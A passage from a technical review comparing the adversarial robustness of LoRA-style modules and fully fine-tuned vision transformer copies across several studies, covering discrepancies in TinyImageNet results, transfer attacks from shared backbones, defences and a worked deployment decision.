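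| Image and patch width, in pixels | Not stated; module size implies 16-pixel patches | 32 and 4 | 32 and 4 | Not stated; weight count implies 32 and 4 |
| Passes over the data | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Learning rate | Not stated | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The number of passes is the same throughout, so it can't explain the differences in scores. The lowest score is probably due to the test rather than the model. The full copy that Eskandar and colleagues trained does well under PGD, but its AutoAttack score is 12 points below its CW score, compared with a difference of 1 to 3.4 points in the other three studies. The gap is wider on Imagenette, where Eskandar and colleagues' full copy trained with TRADES scored 43.6% under CW and 16.33% under AutoAttack. On the same dataset, Yuan and colleagues reported 67.60% under AutoAttack for standard full fine-tuning, and Lv and colleagues reported 60.42%.

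The baseline of Wang and colleagues scores lower under every attack, so it is less robust. Its pretraining data, image size, patch size and number of training passes match those of Yuan and colleagues, and both studies reduced the learning rate after passes 35 and 38. The obvious difference is the initial learning rate, which was 0.04 for Wang and colleagues and 0.1 for Yuan and colleagues. A lower rate would leave the model closer to its ordinary pretrained weights, which fits its higher clean accuracy. Batch size or image augmentation could also contribute.

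Comparing a module from one study with a baseline from another can therefore support almost any conclusion. Yuan and colleagues measured 39.87% for Aurora's tiny module, five points above the full copy tested by Eskandar and colleagues. SAFT scored 41.61%, beating the full baseline in its own study, but plain LoRA scored 45.13% in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

Differences within a study are more reliable, at least on CIFAR-10. FullLoRA finished 1.3 points below full fine-tuning in its own study, 2.1 below in tests by Wang and colleagues, and 1.4 below in those by Lv and colleagues. Its advantage over plain LoRA was less consistent. Yuan and colleagues measured an advantage of 1.8 points and Wang and colleagues 0.4, while Lv and colleagues found FullLoRA 0.1 points behind. The LoRA modules of Lv and colleagues had about twice as many values, which may have left less for the extra normalisation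 to improve. Still, an operator can't rely on FullLoRA to gain two points over plain LoRA.

### The conflict over TinyImageNet

On TinyImageNet, even the gaps measured within each study differ across studies. The rows for Wang and colleagues show LNLoRA, their own version of FullLoRA.

| Study | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 44.79% | 23.46% | 22.07% |
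| Yuan and colleagues | FullLoRA | 45.25% | 22.22% | 20.80% |
| Wang and colleagues | Full fine-tuning | 58.82% | 18.64% | 14.92% |
| Wang and colleagues | FullLoRA | 56.03% | 7.92% | 5.73% |

The module loses 1.3 points in one study and 9.2 in the other, and training times suggest that input size doesn't explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues give the width of TinyImageNet images as 224 pixels, while Wang and colleagues used 64-pixel images and 8-pixel patches, or 64 patches per image. But full fine-tuning took Yuan and colleagues 2.2 hours per 10,000 training images on CIFAR-10, 2.3 on TinyImageNet and 6.6 on Imagenette. The Imagenette time is what 196 patches per image would require, and the TinyImageNet time fits the 64 patches of CIFAR-10. If Yuan and colleagues did use 64 patches for TinyImageNet, both studies processed the same number per image.

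The learning rate is a more plausible explanation for the low robustness of Wang and colleagues' module. Yuan and colleagues used a rate of 5 for FullLoRA, 125 times the only rate that Wang and colleagues state. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so Wang and colleagues' module may have barely moved the model from its ordinary starting point. The scores fit this explanation, because the module kept 56% clean accuracy while gaining very little robustness.

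However, a low rate didn't cause a collapse in other experiments. Lv and colleagues report using a rate of 0.1 and got 47.14% with FullLoRA on CIFAR-10, about the same as Yuan and colleagues got with a rate of 5. Wang and colleagues themselves lost only 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100.

The stated learning rates may not be comparable, because LoRA software often multiplies the module's output by a constant s. The weight change becomes sBA and the gradient for B also grows by a factor of s, so the first update to the model is s² times as large. If s were about 11, it would cancel a 125-fold difference in the learning rate. None of the three studies reports the value of s.

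Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to TinyImageNet's distance from the pretraining data, but this is hard to accept because TinyImageNet consists of downsized ImageNet photographs and their backbone was pretrained on ImageNet. A shortage of images doesn't explain the collapse either, because CIFAR-100 has just as few images per class. Module placement can't account for nine points, since adding modules to the patch embedding and head gained only about one point on CIFAR-10.

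The learning rate is the most likely cause, but nobody has shown this. Repeating the run at rates of 0.04, 0.2, 1 and 5 would settle it. Robust accuracy on the training images would give an earlier clue, because a value also near 6% would mean the module has learned too little, while a high value would mean it has overfitted. Until someone repeats the run at these rates, 5.73% is weak evidence against FullLoRA, and 20.80% needs independent confirmation.

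### Data unlike the training images

Imagenette and TinyImageNet both come from ImageNet, so neither tests how a module on an ImageNet backbone handles an unfamiliar task. Satellite images, medical scans or traffic signs would be a stricter test. An evaluator should retrain both the module and the full copy on the new task, because both may need a different learning rate there.

A check that takes less compute is to reuse the trained models and change only the test images. Wang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of images in the same ten classes.

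| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10.1, clean | CIFAR-10.1, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 43.60% | 72.80% | 25.05% |
| LoRA | 41.58% | 66.50% | 27.10% |
| SAFT | 44.41% | 70.00% | 28.20% |

All three models lost much of their robustness, and LoRA overtook the full copy. LoRA also scored higher on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, by smaller margins of 1.6 and 0.8 points. Leaving most weights unchanged may preserve features that transfer better to new images. But the advantage isn't general, since LoRA scored 0.88% on corrupted TinyImageNet images and the full copy scored 2.57%.

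### Attacks that transfer from a shared backbone

The procedure above assumes an attacker who has the backbone, the module and the head. An attacker who has only the public backbone can still look for perturbations that disrupt its features, then try them on every service built on that backbone. One perturbation method may thus threaten many tasks.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, introduced an attack of this kind on CLIP and vision transformers. It disrupted image classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation without being designed for any of them. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports that a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards an output the attacker chooses, was effective on nearly all the downstream tasks tested.

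Fully fine-tuned copies resist attacks computed on the original model better than small modules do. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared full fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA on ImageNet, using three public models. Attacks computed on the original models remained effective against the LoRA versions but were much weaker against the full copies. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) found attack success almost 10% higher on LoRA-tuned models than on fully tuned ones, although their clean accuracies were similar. Small modules are probably more vulnerable because they change fewer of the features the attacker knows from the original model.

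This protection lasts only while the attacker lacks the fine-tuned weights, and it varies by layer. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called PAP that exploits the early layers because they change little during fine-tuning.

Attacks can also transfer from one module to another. *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification* (2024) tested several kinds of module on one ViT-B. On images made to fool one kind of adapter, a second kind had 40.71% accuracy and LoRA had 49.14%. A hostile customer who has a module of the same design as everyone else's may therefore be more dangerous than an outsider who has only the backbone. Transfer between modules trained for different tasks needs a separate test.

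Zhou and colleagues found that several common defences did little to protect traffic-sign classifiers from attacks developed using a public encoder and unrelated CIFAR-10 images.

- *Distorting the input* with any of 19 methods, even at the highest setting, never reduced the success rate of one attack, AdvEncoder, below 40%.
- *Pruning* the encoder had little effect until it removed at least 60% of the weights, by which point clean accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%.
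- *Distillation*, which trains a new encoder to imitate the old one, left average attack success above 50%.
- *Adversarial training of the head alone* also left it above 50%.
- *Adversarial training of the whole model* improved robustness somewhat but noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues' own method, Gen-AF, adversarially trains the encoder at a very low learning rate and the head at a normal one. A penalty keeps clean images in the same positions relative to one another in the feature space. The method then finds the layers that matter least for robustness and fine-tunes only those on clean images. They report high clean and robust accuracy across six datasets and ten ways of pretraining the encoder. But Gen-AF changes the encoder separately for each task, so the operator must again store a full copy per task.

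For an operator with many tasks, it makes more sense to protect the encoder once. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to do this by tuning a single encoder to stay robust across tasks without retraining for each. Its threat model assumes that attackers work from the original public encoder. An evaluator should also attack the tuned encoder directly, because the protection of every task could otherwise depend on keeping it secret.

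Robust pretraining of the backbone already helps. When the backbone was trained at a perturbation limit of 8/255, *Downstream Transfer Attack* measured attack success rates below 30% against full copies and below 45% against LoRA. Adversarial training of the module may help too. Under the AdaEA attack, the ADAPT-CE prefix lost 21 points of its clean accuracy and the TRADES full copy lost 22. But AdaEA attacks several models together, so this result doesn't show how well an attack designed for one backbone would do.

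The evaluator can test for this risk with two more runs, one using perturbations made on the public backbone and one using perturbations made on another customer's module. The evaluator should still attack the complete model, which is the stricter test.

### A worked decision

Suppose an operator wants to classify photographs like those in CIFAR-10 and is choosing between a full ViT-B copy of 344 MB and a FullLoRA module of 19.4 MB. Before seeing any results, the operator decides to accept a drop in accuracy of at most 2 points under AutoAttack.

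The results of Yuan and colleagues cover most of the test. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for both models.

| Attack | Full copy | FullLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 52.85% | 51.50% |
| PGD-100 | 52.56% | 51.04% |
| CW | 50.26% | 50.36% |
| AutoAttack | 48.26% | 46.97% |
| ZOO (queries only) | 61.38% | 59.46% |

Both models lose a little accuracy as PGD takes more steps, and both score slightly lower under AutoAttack than under CW. ZOO does less damage than the gradient attacks, but it does work, since it reduced an undefended model's accuracy to 1.32%. The full baseline is credible because Lv and colleagues got almost the same score. The operator still has to run the single-step attack and the attack that ignores the module, to check that neither does more damage than PGD on the complete model.

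The measured loss is 1.29 points, but the result depends partly on which 10,000 images are in the test set. Let d be the number of images on which exactly one of the two models withstands AutoAttack. An approximate upper limit on the true loss, with 95% confidence, is

$$1.29+1.645\times\frac{\sqrt{d}}{100}\ \text{points}$$

The module passes if d is 1,200, which gives a limit of 1.86 points, but fails if d is 2,500, which gives a limit of 2.11 points. The dividing line is about 1,860 images. Yuan and colleagues don't report d, so the operator has to run both models and count these images. Differences between training runs add little uncertainty for FullLoRA, whose five runs had a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but the full copy should also be trained more than once.

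If the count is 1,200, the operator should store the module for this task. X-rays need their own module, full baseline and test. If the X-ray module scored nine points below the baseline, the operator should first try other learning rates, and keep a full copy if none of them closed the gap.
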